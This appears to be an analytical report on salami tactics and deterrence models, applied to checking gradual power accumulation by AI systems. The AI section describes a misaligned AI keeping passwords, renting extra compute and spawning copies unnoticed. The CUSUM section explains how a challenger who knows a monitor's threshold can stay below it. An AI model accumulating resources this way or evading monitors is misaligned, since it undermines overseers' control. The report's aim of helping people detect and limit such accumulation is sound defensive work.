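# Countering Salami Tactics: The Record of States and Its Use for Checking Gradual AI Power Accumulation

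## Salami tactics and three ways to answer them

Salami tactics are repeated limited gains at a rival's expense, each too small to provoke major retaliation. Examples in the political scientist Richard Maass's *Salami Tactics* (2021) include China's patrols and construction around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and Russia's gradual extension of border fences inside Georgia. No single patrol or fence is worth a war to the countries it harms, but over some years their losses can add up to something they would have fought to keep.

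Governments have answered salami tactics in three broad ways. They have repeatedly punished small gains, hoping the punishments would add up, they have written rules that judge a series of acts by its total, and they have bound themselves in advance to escalate. This record is also useful outside international politics, because AI systems could similarly gain resources and influence in steps that nobody thinks worth stopping.

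### Where the term comes from

The phrase "salami tactics" goes back to Mátyás Rákosi, who led the Hungarian Communists after the Second World War. In the free elections of 1945, his party won 17 per cent of the vote and the Smallholders Party 56.5 per cent. Time's *Hungary Salami Tactics*, a news report of April 1952, relays Rákosi's account of how the Communists still came to run the country. They joined a coalition and then demanded "a little more each day". They first requested only state control of the banks, and later the nationalisation of just three big ones. Land reform at first spared farms of less than 171 acres. The party dealt with the Protestant churches before the Catholic one.

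Rákosi made one exception to this gradual approach when the Communists took full control of the Interior Ministry's secret police on the first day and refused to share it with their partners. Soviet troops were also in the country, which Rákosi admitted ruled out armed revolt. The Communists took the rest of their power gradually, under the protection of a force that nobody in Hungary could challenge.

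The historian Peter Kenez (2022), in *Before the Uprising*, thinks Rákosi gave himself too much credit, because the Hungarian Communists had no careful plan for removing the opposition. In his account, they pressed harder as the Cold War developed and Moscow allowed, encouraged or ordered them to. Kenez agrees that the party wanted unlimited power. But a party with a steady aim can make a series of small gains without a schedule, and Hungarians who lived through those years saw a series of crises whose direction became clear only later.

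The American strategist Thomas Schelling applied the phrase to the Cold War in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He joked that a child must have invented the tactic. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades, arguing at every point that nothing has really changed. The rule fails because "in the water" has no exact meaning. Schelling thought most commitments between states share this defect. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, and nobody knows exactly where it lies. A challenger can probe below the threshold, call the trespass an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise continue.

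He thought the method could fail. He wrote that the Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realizing how little more the United States would tolerate.

### What counts as a slice

People used the term "salami tactics" loosely for decades. Maass defines it by four features: rivalry, faits accomplis, limited scope and possible repetition. In an invented case with all four, a farmer moves a boundary fence one metre into a neighbour's field each spring, gaining a strip worth $200. Going to court would cost the neighbour $5,000, so the neighbour lets it pass. After thirty years, the neighbour has lost land worth $6,000, and the farmer's barn stands on the part taken first.

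Rivalry means a lasting competition in which each side counts the other's gain as its own loss. The farmers will still be neighbours next spring, so a lost metre matters for what may follow as well as for the $200. Maass excludes isolated episodes, such as China's reabsorption of Hong Kong, because they lack this rivalry.

A fait accompli is a change that one side imposes without the other's consent, leaving the other to accept it or take on the burden of reversing it. If a neighbour moves a fence overnight, the owner, rather than the neighbour, now has to start the quarrel. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of that political scientist's new book on conquest, describes the territorial form, in which a challenger seizes a small region and then tries to avoid war.

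Salami tactics and faits accomplis overlap but are not the same. War on the Rocks, an outlet for writing on security, cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, a standard example of a fait accompli that involved no gradual advance. Rákosi's methods, in turn, do not fully fit Maass's definition, because many of his slices were demands that his partners conceded. Unlike the victim of a fait accompli, a partner who faces a demand can refuse before anything changes.

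Limited scope means that each gain hurts the victim less than reversing it would. The tactic fails if the challenger underestimates how much the victim cares. Repetition only has to be possible. Maass treats salami tactics as a policy, not an outcome, so a first slice that the defender blocks still qualifies, and so does a run of gains by an opportunist with broad ambitions and no timetable. Hungary, as Kenez describes it, would therefore qualify.

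Analysts often describe the same events as gray-zone activity, meaning coercion that stays below the level that would bring a military response. Maass notes that critics have found the term too broad to yield precise advice. A single cyber intrusion can count as gray-zone activity even if it takes nothing that accumulates. The term "salami tactics" is narrower because it refers to a sequence of gains, which a defender can at least try to count.

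### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to penalize it afterward, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. Schaub (2009) treats both as ways to change how an adversary compares the expected value of defiance with that of compliance. Deterrence succeeds when defiance has the lower expected value. Punishment lowers that value by adding penalties, and denial lowers it by reducing the benefits.

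Suppose the neighbour would gain $200 by moving the fence and sees a one-in-twenty chance of a court order that would cost him $2,000. His expected cost is $100, so he moves the fence. If the chance of a court order rose to one in five, his expected cost would be $400 and he would leave the fence alone. A stone wall that he could shift in only one attempt out of four would also stop him, because his expected gain would fall to $50 while his expected cost stayed at $100.

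Small gains are hard to deter with punishment because the threat has to be believable, and few people believe a threat to file a $5,000 lawsuit over a $200 strip. A threat to go to war over a reef is hard to believe for the same reason. Maass therefore ranks denial, together with cheaper and more varied punishments, above threats of military retaliation after the fact. But denial has to be in place beforehand. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) explains that it requires enough force in or near the likely site of aggression to make victory difficult or impossible. That is expensive, and Maass concedes that salami tactics tend to target peripheral interests, which the defender may not want to spend that much to protect. The three answers below are different ways to close the gap between the value of a slice and the cost of responding to it.

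### The three answers

Cumulative deterrence is the use of many limited blows and successful defences over years to convince an opponent that its aim is out of reach. The idea is associated with Israel, whose policymakers have relied on it against terrorism, according to Lieberman (2025) in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*. Classic theory counts any outbreak of armed action as a failure of deterrence. Bahadur (2013) compares the Israeli variant to a savings account, because each forceful response after ordinary deterrence fails adds to a reputation that the country can draw on later. Kirchofer (2017), in *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, describes it as a tool for managing a conflict over a long period that can at best prepare the ground for a political settlement.

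The farmer who adopts this answer pulls up the posts every spring. It demands stamina above all, because the defender has to act again in every round and has no single victory to point to. Each blow must also stay small enough to avoid the larger war that both sides fear. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for reviews in security studies, relays the scholar Adamsky's objection that continuous forceful pressure is not deterrence, since deterrence is supposed to make force unnecessary. There is also a practical problem, because when attacks continue, supporters of the method can always reply that the defender has not yet used enough force. Anyone who wants to test the method therefore has to decide beforehand what would count as failure.

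This report uses "aggregate trigger" to mean a rule that depends on the total or pattern of acts rather than on any single act. Schelling comes close to the idea when he remarks that small violations of a truce can keep growing without any one of them being the straw that breaks the camel's back. An aggregate trigger sets the limit on the total in advance. The farmer would mark the line in the original deed with a stone and resolve to sue once the fence stood three metres past it, however slowly it got there. A rule can also depend on the pattern of acts. In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island in Nationalist Chinese hands, depending on whether the attack was part of an assault on Formosa, now usually called Taiwan.

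To apply such a rule, the defender has to keep a baseline and a running count, and decide what belongs in the count. The defender also needs some nerve, because the act that crosses the limit may be as trivial as all the earlier ones, and a large response to it then has to be justified by citing those earlier acts. A challenger who knows the limit can also take everything up to it.

Advance commitments are steps taken beforehand that make a later response automatic, or make it damaging not to respond. Schelling's chapter is largely about how to make such commitments. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy must plan for a fight. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. More often, governments stake their reputation. They declare a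 red line, a limit whose crossing is supposed to bring a stated or implied response, or they post a tripwire, a small force placed so that an attack on it is expected to draw in a larger one. The 7,000 American soldiers in Cold War Berlin could not have held the city, but Schelling wrote that they could die in a manner that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. The American Interest distinguishes tripwires from denial because a tripwire is meant to activate retaliation, not to inflict pain on the spot.

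This answer takes away the defender's freedom to reconsider, and how well it works depends on how well the line is drawn. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe a hypothetical Soviet move on West Berlin in which a division moves up to keep things calm after some border clashes, then the corridor to the city closes, then East Germany offers to supply the inhabitants. At each stage the Americans have to ask whether this is an invasion yet, and a threat to respond to "invasion" would never have been triggered. Schelling saw the same weakness in the response to the Berlin Wall, when the Western powers were able to interpret their obligations as not requiring force and chose to do so. He also warned that such promises lose value when a government makes too many, which limits how many small things any state can protect this way.

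The farmer could combine all three by pulling up posts each spring, keeping the stone as a measure, and leaving money with a lawyer instructed to sue at three metres.

### Gradual accumulation by AI systems

Gradual AI power accumulation means growth, in small steps, in what an AI system or group of AI systems controls: computing power, money, access rights, running copies and influence over decisions. Here, "holdings" means all of these together. Holdings can grow in two different ways.

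A misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could deliberately gather resources in small steps. It might keep a password after the task that required it has ended, rent slightly more computing than the job needs, or start one more copy of itself. An engineer who noticed any of these could reasonably attribute it to a bug. People could also hand influence to AI step by step without anyone intending the result. A firm might let an AI system choose its suppliers, then screen job applicants, then direct investment, because its competitors are doing the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a drift could strip humans of influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. It contrasts this with the more familiar scenario in which misaligned systems act abruptly to seize a decisive advantage.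 A patient misaligned system would seek power deliberately, as in that scenario, but do so gradually.

The difference matters for every measure described above. A system that gathers holdings on purpose resembles the neighbour with the fence, and a defender can at least ask whether threats or obstacles would change its behaviour. In a drift, there is no fait accompli, because people agree to each step, and there is nobody to threaten. A limit on total holdings could still apply, but people would have to enforce it against their own convenience. Someone looking only at a ledger of holdings might not be able to tell which was happening.

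The question is whether any of the three answers has stopped gradual gains between states, and whether those that did could help people limit what AI systems accumulate. Formal models address when it is rational to accept a small loss. Case histories from Israel, cyberspace, the China Seas and Ukraine show how defenders responded to long series of small acts, and historical counts help to check whether the famous cases are typical. Survey experiments test whether a commitment changes what people will support when the time comes to act on it. Legal texts show how lawyers have tried to write rules for a series of acts, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium is a case where inspectors measured a total against an agreed limit. This evidence concerns governments and the people who run them, so its value for AI depends on how closely an AI system gathering resources resembles a rival state.

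## Models of why small losses go unanswered

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass models the choice between accepting a small loss and taking on the burden of reversing it as a two-move game. The challenger decides whether to impose a change, and the defender then accepts it or retaliates. Retaliation includes force, sanctions and other nonmilitary pressure.

### The defender's choice

The defender weighs the present loss (i), the further losses it expects if the present one stands (x), the burden of retaliating (r), and the probability that retaliating reverses the present loss (v).

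A defender who accepts the change loses i + x. A defender who retaliates pays r for certain and, if the attempt fails, loses i + x as well. Failure has probability 1 − v, so the expected loss from retaliating is r + (1 − v)(i + x). Retaliation is the better choice when

r + (1 − v)(i + x) < i + x,

which simplifies to

r < v(i + x).

The right-hand side is the loss that retaliation prevents on average.

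Suppose r = 5, v = 0.5, i = 2 and x = 4, in any common unit of value. The defender loses 6 if it accepts the change. If it retaliates, it loses 5 plus half of 6, or 8 in all, so it yields. It does so without being short-sighted, since it expects the later losses to be twice as large as the present one and counts them in full.

With the other terms unchanged, the defender would retaliate if r fell below 3, v rose above about 0.83, x rose above 8, or i rose above 6.

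Schelling describes a case in which a defender found an easy response. In June 1945, French troops under de Gaulle occupied a province in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Expelling an ally by force would have been extremely disruptive, so President Truman instead told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the pressure worked. In the model's terms, Truman's response had a low r and a high v, but few defenders have that much leverage over a challenger.

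Penalizing inaction can also change the result. Maass's model has no term for this, but we can easily add a penalty k for a defender who accepts the change. The condition for retaliating becomes r < v(i + x) + k, and in the example k must exceed 2. The penalty might be a lost election or a loss of standing with other rivals. Many advance commitments work by raising k before the challenger moves. The penalty should cover only harms that are not counted in x, which already includes whatever the same challenger is expected to take next.

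The model also assumes that retaliation discourages later gains only if it reverses the present one. Supporters of cumulative deterrence would object that retaliation can discourage the challenger even when it recovers nothing. If any retaliation would end the series, which is a generous assumption, acting in the example would save all 4 of the later losses and, on average, 1 of the present 2. The total saved is 5, exactly what the defender would lose by retaliating. A defender facing a longer series would have a stronger reason to act. But the argument for repeated punishment depends on how much each act of retaliation reduces later losses, and only evidence from actual conflicts can establish that.

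### The challenger's choice

The challenger pays c to carry out the change. It gains i now and expects further gains of its own, which Maass calls xS to distinguish them from the further losses the defender fears. If it expects the defender to yield, it goes ahead whenever i + xS exceeds c. If it expects retaliation, it must also allow for a punishment u and for the chance of losing what it took, so it goes ahead only when

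(1 − v)(i + xS) > c + u.

Let c = 1 and xS = 4 in the running example. A challenger who expects no response compares a gain of 6 with a cost of 1. A challenger who is certain of retaliation still expects to keep 3, so it goes ahead unless the punishment exceeds 2. Willingness to respond is therefore not enough to deter a challenger. Maass uses the second case to explain why Russia annexed Crimea when it probably expected sanctions.

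He concludes that salami tactics are most attractive under five conditions:

- retaliation would cost the defender a great deal
- the defender would be unlikely to reverse the change
- the challenger can carry out the change cheaply
- the defender has little fear of further losses
- the challenger expects further gains

A challenger can influence most of these. It can call the disputed place a core interest and threaten counter-retaliation, which raises r. It can change conditions on the ground quickly, which lowers v, and use sympathetic local people to keep c down. It can also deny any wider ambition, or blame private citizens for the intrusion. A challenger who plans to take 4 more but persuades the defender to expect only 1 reduces the value of retaliating from 3 to 1.5. Maass's model allows for this deception because the two sides can hold different forecasts, whereas earlier models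 of repeated faits accomplis assumed that both sides discounted the future equally.

Maass also combines the two sides' calculations in one inequality, r > v(c + xR − xS), where xR is the defender's x. The inequality shows the direction of each term's effect, but the two separate conditions are needed to settle a particular case, because the inequality can hold when one of them fails. If r fell to 2 in the example, the inequality would still hold, but the defender could save 3 by spending 2 and would retaliate.

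The chance of reversal, v, matters so much because it affects both sides' calculations. If v rises from 0.5 to 0.9, retaliation saves the defender 5.4, more than the 5 it would spend on retaliating. The challenger can then expect to keep only 0.6, less than the 1 it would spend, so it does not act even if the defender can inflict no punishment. Reducing what the defender spends on retaliation changes only the defender's calculation. This difference explains Maass's preference for denial.

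### The slice at the limit

An aggregate trigger, under which the defender waits to retaliate until its losses add up to something worth fighting for, still lets the challenger take everything up to the threshold. Suppose the defender announces that it will retaliate once its total losses pass 20, and the challenger takes 2 at a time. A challenger who believes the announcement will take ten slices and stop.

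A challenger who doubts the announcement takes an eleventh slice. The defender now faces the same choice as before, whether to give up 5 to save 3. Retaliating would not recover the 20 units already lost, so the defender has no reason to enforce the limit, even though it had a good reason to announce it.

The neighbour who resolved to sue once the fence stood three metres over the line has this problem too. Even if a court is certain to return all three metres, the lawsuit costs $5,000 and recovers land worth $600. It pays only if it also prevents the loss of more than 22 further strips worth $200 each. At the first metre, it had to prevent the loss of more than 24, so waiting has barely improved the case for suing.

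A limit becomes believable when crossing it changes one of the terms in the defender's calculation. Crossing it might raise x, because a challenger who knowingly crosses an agreed line gives the defender grounds to expect much more of the same. If x jumps from 4 to 9, retaliation saves 5.5, which is enough to justify it. Crossing the line might also add a penalty k, because a government that drew the line in public is penalized for backing down.

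The defender could instead try to take back everything lost since the count began. In the example, i would become 22, and retaliation with an even chance of success would save 13. But reversing eleven slices usually takes more effort than reversing one, and the oldest may by then be hard to undo, like the strip under the farmer's barn. The defender can use a running total to decide when to act, but needs some other reason to act.

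### Commitment and reputation

Schelling thought that reputation was often that reason. He argued that the United States had to respond in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe its promises about another. In his extreme example, if the United States let the Soviet Union have California and then attacked in full force when it tried to take Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise". Conceding California would have implied that the United States would not resist over Texas either.

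In the model, this damage to other commitments is part of k. It can make a defender fight for something of little value in itself, but the defender does not fully control it. Schelling pointed out that it depends largely on the adversary's expectations, since a place becomes a test of resolve only when both sides regard it as one. A government also cannot easily drop the obligation later. Schelling wrote that the United States may have regretted its commitment to Quemoy by 1958 but had no graceful way to withdraw.

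Salami tactics exploit this dependence on expectations. Other governments will notice if a defender abandons a city, but they may draw no conclusion if it ignores a patrol that strayed over a line, particularly when the challenger says the patrol was lost. The defender's reputation therefore suffers least when it ignores the acts it most needs help resisting.

Economists have studied reputation through the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978. A company has shops in twenty towns and faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. In any single town, sharing the market costs the company less than a price war. Fighting in the first town still seems sensible, as a warning to the other nineteen competitors.

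In the twentieth town, the company has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market there whatever it did earlier. The competitor in that town knows this and enters. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten accepted the logic but doubted that a sensible company would behave this way, so he called the result a paradox.

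In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt can make the warning credible. Suppose the competitors think there is one chance in a hundred that the company always fights. An ordinary company then has a reason to fight early, because sharing a market even once would reveal that it is ordinary. If each competitor would lose as much from a price war as it would gain from peaceful entry, then in Kreps and Wilson's solution nobody enters the first fourteen towns, and competitors begin to test the company only when few towns remain.

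This result is less useful to a defender facing salami tactics than to a company facing new competitors. In the game, everyone can tell whether the company fought, and each competitor gets one chance. A state's rival comes back repeatedly and can choose probes so slight that yielding to them reveals little. Maass notes that even a failed attempt may teach the challenger how far the defender is willing to go.

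Schelling suggested a less demanding kind of reputation, for being occasionally unreasonable. A state that cannot maintain a reliable tripwire everywhere might do nearly as well in the long run with a booby trap placed at random. In Maass's model, with the earlier numbers and a punishment of 7, the challenger stays put if it thinks the chance of a response is greater than one half. With a punishment of 17, a chance greater than one in four is enough. The defender can then ignore most slices, but each response has to be severe, and in the running example the defender still loses more by responding than it directly saves. People also have to believe that the defender will carry out the punishment.

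### Concessions that shift power

Some gains make the next one easier. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that divide a territory between them. In each period, one state imposes a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. War is destructive and eliminates the loser. In the simplest version, each state's chance of winning equals the share of territory it held before the new division. Both states know all of this.

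Suppose that two states start with half the territory each, and that war would do the defender harm equal to the value of the whole territory for one period. Both value next period's holdings at 90 per cent of this period's. Fearon's formula then gives a slice of 1 per cent of the territory in every period. The defender accepts each slice and has nothing left after fifty periods. If the states are more patient and value the next period at 95 per cent, the slice shrinks to a quarter of 1 per cent, and the defender still loses everything, but over two hundred periods.

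A defender with full knowledge of the future would still agree to this, because the shrinking stream of territory is worth about as much to it as going to war. At the 90 per cent rate, holding half the territory undisturbed forever is worth 5. Going to war at once is worth 4, because the defender has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10 and loses 1 by fighting. The shrinking stream is also worth about 4. The challenger has taken what the defender would have lost by fighting, and has spread the loss out so that the worst of it falls in a distant future that matters little to the defender.

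If territory had no effect on military strength, the challenger in this example would take 10 per cent at once and then stop. Because territory does affect strength, the defender refuses to give up that much at once. Fearon agrees with the common intuition that people resist harder when a concession would weaken them later. This resistance makes each loss smaller, but in this example the defender eventually loses all the territory instead of 10 per cent.

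Whether the challenger stops taking territory depends on how much each gain improves its odds of winning a war. If each gain adds little, the slices get smaller and the border settles. In one version of Fearon's model, where territory affects the odds half as much as before, the challenger stops at 70 per cent of the territory. If small gains shift the odds sharply, the slices grow and the state that starts with a sufficient advantage takes over the other.

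The defender may fight if a small concession would suddenly reduce its strength. Fearon's examples are a river, a mountain range and strategic ground such as the Golan Heights. Both sides could be better off if the challenger took the ground and promised not to exploit it, but once it held the ground, it would have an incentive to break the promise. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and in bargaining over issues that affect future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis.

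A similar thing happens when territory can change hands only in lumps. A patient enough defender will fight for even the smallest lump, because holding it over all future periods is worth more to it than avoiding a war. A challenger who prefers the existing border to war then leaves the border alone. The tactic therefore depends on small slices, and anything that forces a challenger to bundle its gains makes them easier to resist.

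A defender has its own reason to resist the slice that crosses its limit if the limit is set where the balance of power really changes, because x jumps at that point. If the limit is an arbitrary point in a gradual change, the defender has to rely on reputation or some other penalty. The defender in Fearon's model faces an unusually hard choice, since its only alternative to yielding is a war that one side will not survive. If it had milder responses of the kind Maass includes, the challenger would have to take smaller slices or stop sooner.

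### When the defender cannot see clearly

In Fearon's model, the defender always knows exactly how much it has lost. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) drops that assumption. A claimant takes some amount, and a responder sees only a noisy signal of that amount before deciding whether to accept the loss or start a conflict. For instance, the responder might see an installation on a disputed island without knowing whether it is for civilian or military use.

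In the one-round version, whenever the two sides reach agreement, the claimant takes everything the responder would give up to avoid a conflict. The responder accepts if the signal is low enough and fights if it is higher. It has to fight sometimes, because a claimant who could count on acceptance would take still more. The two sides therefore sometimes fight even though they understand each other's interests perfectly. If the noise has a standard deviation as large as the whole prize, they reach agreement only 38 per cent of the time. Assurances from the claimant do not help, since any claimant would say its claim was small.

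Repetition changes this when both sides can see the signal. The claimant can then keep to a smaller share while the responder contests any signal above a fixed threshold. If the responder does not contest one, both sides take it as a sign that deterrence has broken down and may switch to permanent conflict. Fear of that conflict gives the responder a reason to enforce the threshold.

Wolitzky finds that deterrence is impossible for a large class of strategies when only the responder sees the signal. A responder whose share is better than what it would get from conflict would accept the loss whatever the signal showed, because the claimant could not know that the responder had ignored a bad one. The claimant would realise this and take more. A responder who wants a limit to deter should therefore let the claimant see the count of losses. Officials may learn from a secret count that they are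 losing ground, but in this model it does little to make them enforce the limit.

Public signals do not prevent mistakes, because the responder will sometimes see a high reading when the claimant has kept within its share. In a version of the model where a single rejection leads to permanent conflict, conflict becomes almost certain over time. Defenders who expect false alarms therefore need responses they can reverse.

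### Finding a pattern in noisy readings

In Schelling's example, a wading child argues that since he goes back and forth, "it all averages out". A parent could check this by measuring his depth over time, because honest accidents fall on both sides of a baseline and roughly cancel, while deliberate small gains add up.

The British statistician E. S. Page devised a way to look for such accumulation in 1954, for use in industrial inspection. The inspector takes a reading y(t) in each period and keeps a running score:

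S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + y(t) − a)

The allowance a is how much movement the inspector ignores in each period, and the alarm sounds when the score S exceeds a threshold h. With an allowance of 0.25, readings of 1, 0, 1, −0.5 and 1 give scores of 0.75, 0.5, 1.25, 0.5 and 1.25. The score never falls below zero, so a long quiet stretch does not offset the challenger's later moves.

Suppose the readings average zero when nobody is encroaching, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A challenger then starts to take 0.5 in every period, an amount too small to distinguish from noise in any single reading. The table gives the average number of periods before each of three alarms sounds. All three have nearly the same rate of false alarms.

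| Alarm | Nobody encroaching | Taking 0.5 per period | Taking 0.1 per period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any single reading above 3 | 741 | 161 | 536 |
| Running score, a = 0.25, h = 8 | 738 | 29 | 264 |
| Running score, a = 0, h = 26 | 738 | 52 | 222 |

These figures are illustrative and do not describe an actual border. The first row comes directly from the normal distribution, and the others come from a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund.

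Against a challenger taking 0.5 units per period, the running score with an allowance of 0.25 triggers an alarm after about 29 periods, when the defender has lost roughly 14 units. An inspector who waits for one alarming reading takes about 161 periods, by which time the defender has lost roughly 80 units. The running score is faster with the same instruments because it includes earlier readings.

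Slower encroachment is harder to catch. A challenger who takes 0.1 units per period stays below the allowance, so the score tends to drift back towards zero, and the alarm sounds only if a chance run of noise pushes the score up. This takes 264 periods on average, by which time the challenger has taken about 26 units. Without noise, the alarm would never sound. Reducing the allowance to zero helps a little with this slow challenger, but the threshold must then be much higher to avoid extra false alarms. With both changes, catching the faster challenger takes nearly twice as long.

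Page's method was designed for factories, where the process being inspected does not try to evade detection. A challenger who knew the threshold and the allowance could gain almost the whole threshold in a burst, then exactly the allowance in every later period, without triggering a response. A running score with an allowance therefore limits the rate of gain but not the total. A defender who cares about the total also needs to count all gains from a fixed baseline for as long as the rivalry lasts.

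An alarm gives the defender evidence that the small losses will continue, which should raise x. In the running example, x has to rise from 4 to more than 8 before the defender will act. If the challenger can see the same readings, the alarm can also serve as the public signal that Wolitzky's line requires. The alarm does not reduce what the defender loses by retaliating.

### Applying the models to real disputes

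The numbers in these examples are invented, and nobody can measure r, v or x directly. This makes the models too easy to fit after the event. If a government yielded, an analyst can say that it must have expected to lose too much by retaliating, and if it fought, that it must have feared further losses. Neither explanation tests the models. A fair test needs evidence from before the decision, such as what officials expected to lose by responding and what they expected to lose next.

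Every term in Maass's model is an estimate by the challenger's leaders, including what they think the defender fears. If the defender values the stakes differently than they assume, it may respond when they expected it to yield. One government's records can therefore explain only part of what happened.

The models are better at showing whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In Fearon's model, the weaker state disappears when small gains bring large increases in power. Fearon points out that one might instead expect borders to be most stable then, since each side would have strong reasons to stand firm. Anyone who still expects stability has to say which of Fearon's assumptions is wrong, though the result does not show how any actual border will move.

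## Repeated punishment in Israel and in cyberspace

Cumulative deterrence works only if each act of retaliation reduces the attacks that follow. Most of the evidence comes from Israel, which has retaliated against armies, infiltrators and militant groups since its founding in 1948. The United States has tried a related approach against foreign hackers, but its record is shorter.

### What accumulates

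Doron Almog, an Israeli general who had recently commanded the country's southern front, set out the idea in *Cumulative Deterrence and the War on Terrorism* (2004), an article in the US Army War College's journal, *Parameters*. A Belfer Center notice for one of his talks, *Cumulative Deterrence and Its Application*, credits his troops with stopping every attempt to breach the barrier around Gaza. *The Cumulative Cyber Deterrence* (Turunen and Kari, 2022) describes his method as working on two levels. Israel cultivates a general image of overwhelming military superiority, and it also responds to specific hostile acts with specific blows, which should be quick, predictable and proportionate to the attack.

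An enemy can replace the weapons and commanders it loses, so repeated punishment has to work by gradually changing what the enemy believes. In Kirchofer's account, Israel's enemies learn to expect retaliation, lose hope of eliminating the country any time soon, and moderate their attacks. The Zionist leader Ze'ev Jabotinsky argued similarly in 1923 that once the Arabs of Palestine had given up hope of breaching an "iron wall", moderates would take over the leadership and make peace.

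The belief has to reach a militant group's supporters as well as the people who order attacks. A group can survive on revenge and publicity without getting nearer to its main goal if its supporters still see attacks as successes. Where Israel cannot easily reach a group, it pressures whoever controls the territory the group operates from. Kirchofer's example is Jordan, which drove out the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in 1970 after Israeli pressure, though the PLO had also become a threat to the Jordanian king.

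Rid (2012), in *Deterrence Beyond the State*, compares the method to criminal law. Jailing a burglar does not prove that the law against burglary has failed. Similarly, he argues, a series of swift, measured military responses can maintain general norms of behaviour over a long period.

The scholar Uri Bar-Joseph distinguishes several aims of deterrence that people often confuse, and *The Failure of Deterrence* (Spiegel and Inbar, 2026) adopts his terms. "Cumulative deterrence" aims to persuade the Arab world that it cannot destroy Israel, "strategic deterrence" to prevent the next war, and "current deterrence" to contain everyday attacks. Israel could achieve any one of these and fail at the others.

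Later writers also applied the word "cumulative" to everyday attacks. The Israeli academic Shmuel Bar, whom Kirchofer cites, expected Israel to tolerate less violence after each round of fighting with Hamas, the Islamist group that has ruled Gaza since 2007. The rounds should then become less violent over time. This prediction can be tested against events, unlike the general claim that force builds reputation.

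### Arab states and the quiet borders

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, did not think his country could win a final battle against neighbours with so many more people. He expected second, third and fourth rounds of fighting, and hoped that repeated failure would eventually persuade the Arab states to stop trying.

After the war of 1967, most Arab governments dropped the idea of defeating Israel by conventional means, and Egypt signed a peace treaty in 1979. In 2002, every member of the Arab League endorsed a plan that offered Israel recognition. Spiegel and Inbar, who are severe critics of Israeli deterrence policy, count this as a real success. But they attribute it mainly to denial, meaning that Arab leaders concluded they could not destroy Israel but were still willing to fight it. Egypt went to war again in 1973, six years after a crushing defeat, to force Israel into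 negotiations. It recovered the Sinai Peninsula through the treaty, which gave it a good reason to make peace apart from any fear of Israel.

Smaller reprisals have a weaker record. In the early 1950s, Israel answered infiltration from Egypt and Jordan with raids across the border. Its chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, said that the army could not protect every water pipe and orchard worker, but could make the consequences of attacks more than Arab governments would tolerate. He believed that the reprisals deterred many people, while Moshe Sharett, who was prime minister for part of this period, doubted that they would improve security at all. Israel has also argued that many small raids can legally count as one attack.

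Lieberman finds that Israel's punitive raids did not stop Egypt. A raid on Gaza in February 1955 humiliated the Egyptian leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, but infiltration continued because he thought Israel was bluffing about going to war. Israel invaded Sinai in 1956, and deterrence then held for eleven years. Besides the absence of war, Lieberman cites Nasser's public admission that he could not use force, even though other Arab governments were putting heavy pressure on him to act. When Nasser moved troops towards Israel in 1960, an Israeli mobilisation was enough to end the crisis.

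Israel had also withdrawn from Sinai, and United Nations peacekeepers stood on the Egyptian side of the border until Nasser expelled them in May 1967, weeks before the next war. Israel won that war even more decisively but kept Sinai, and Egypt resumed fighting within months. Lieberman thinks holding the territory turned a contest of military strength into one of endurance, in which Egypt had more reason to persist.

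The conflict in Lebanon followed a similar course. Israeli operations in 1993 and 1996 did not stabilize the border, where the Lebanese militant group Hezbollah was fighting Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon. Attacks fell sharply after Israel withdrew in 2000. Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in 2006, which led to a month of war and then, by Lieberman's count, seventeen years of successful deterrence. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the capture if he had known what would follow. But Hezbollah also spent years fighting in Syria's civil war, and used the quiet to build up its arsenal.

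The best-known quiet periods, with Egypt and with Lebanon, fit cumulative deterrence poorly. In both cases, years of limited punishment failed, and quiet came only after a war. Israel had also given up its neighbour's land by then, or soon did. The two cases are better evidence that a large war and a withdrawal bring quiet than that small punishments gradually do.

### Suicide bombings and the move to rockets

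Kirchofer finds stronger evidence for punishment in the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s. In June 2003, Israel tried and failed to kill Abdel Aziz al-Rantissi, a senior Hamas leader. A Palestinian politician who was involved recalled asking Hamas whether it would be better off with its founders alive. Hamas soon agreed to a ceasefire and committed no violence for more than a month. In the spring of 2004, Israel killed Rantissi and Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. Hamas carried out only one more suicide attack that year and had stopped them altogether by 2007.

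Israel was also building a barrier in the West Bank, adding checkpoints and improving its intelligence. These measures helped its security service stop 95 per cent of attempted attacks by 2004. Another Hamas leader, Khaled Meshaal, attributed the decline to "difficulties on the ground", which suggests many bombers were unable, rather than unwilling, to attack. As bombings became harder, Hamas fired more rockets and mortars. Israel had drawn its red lines around suicide bombings, and they did not clearly cover these less deadly weapons.

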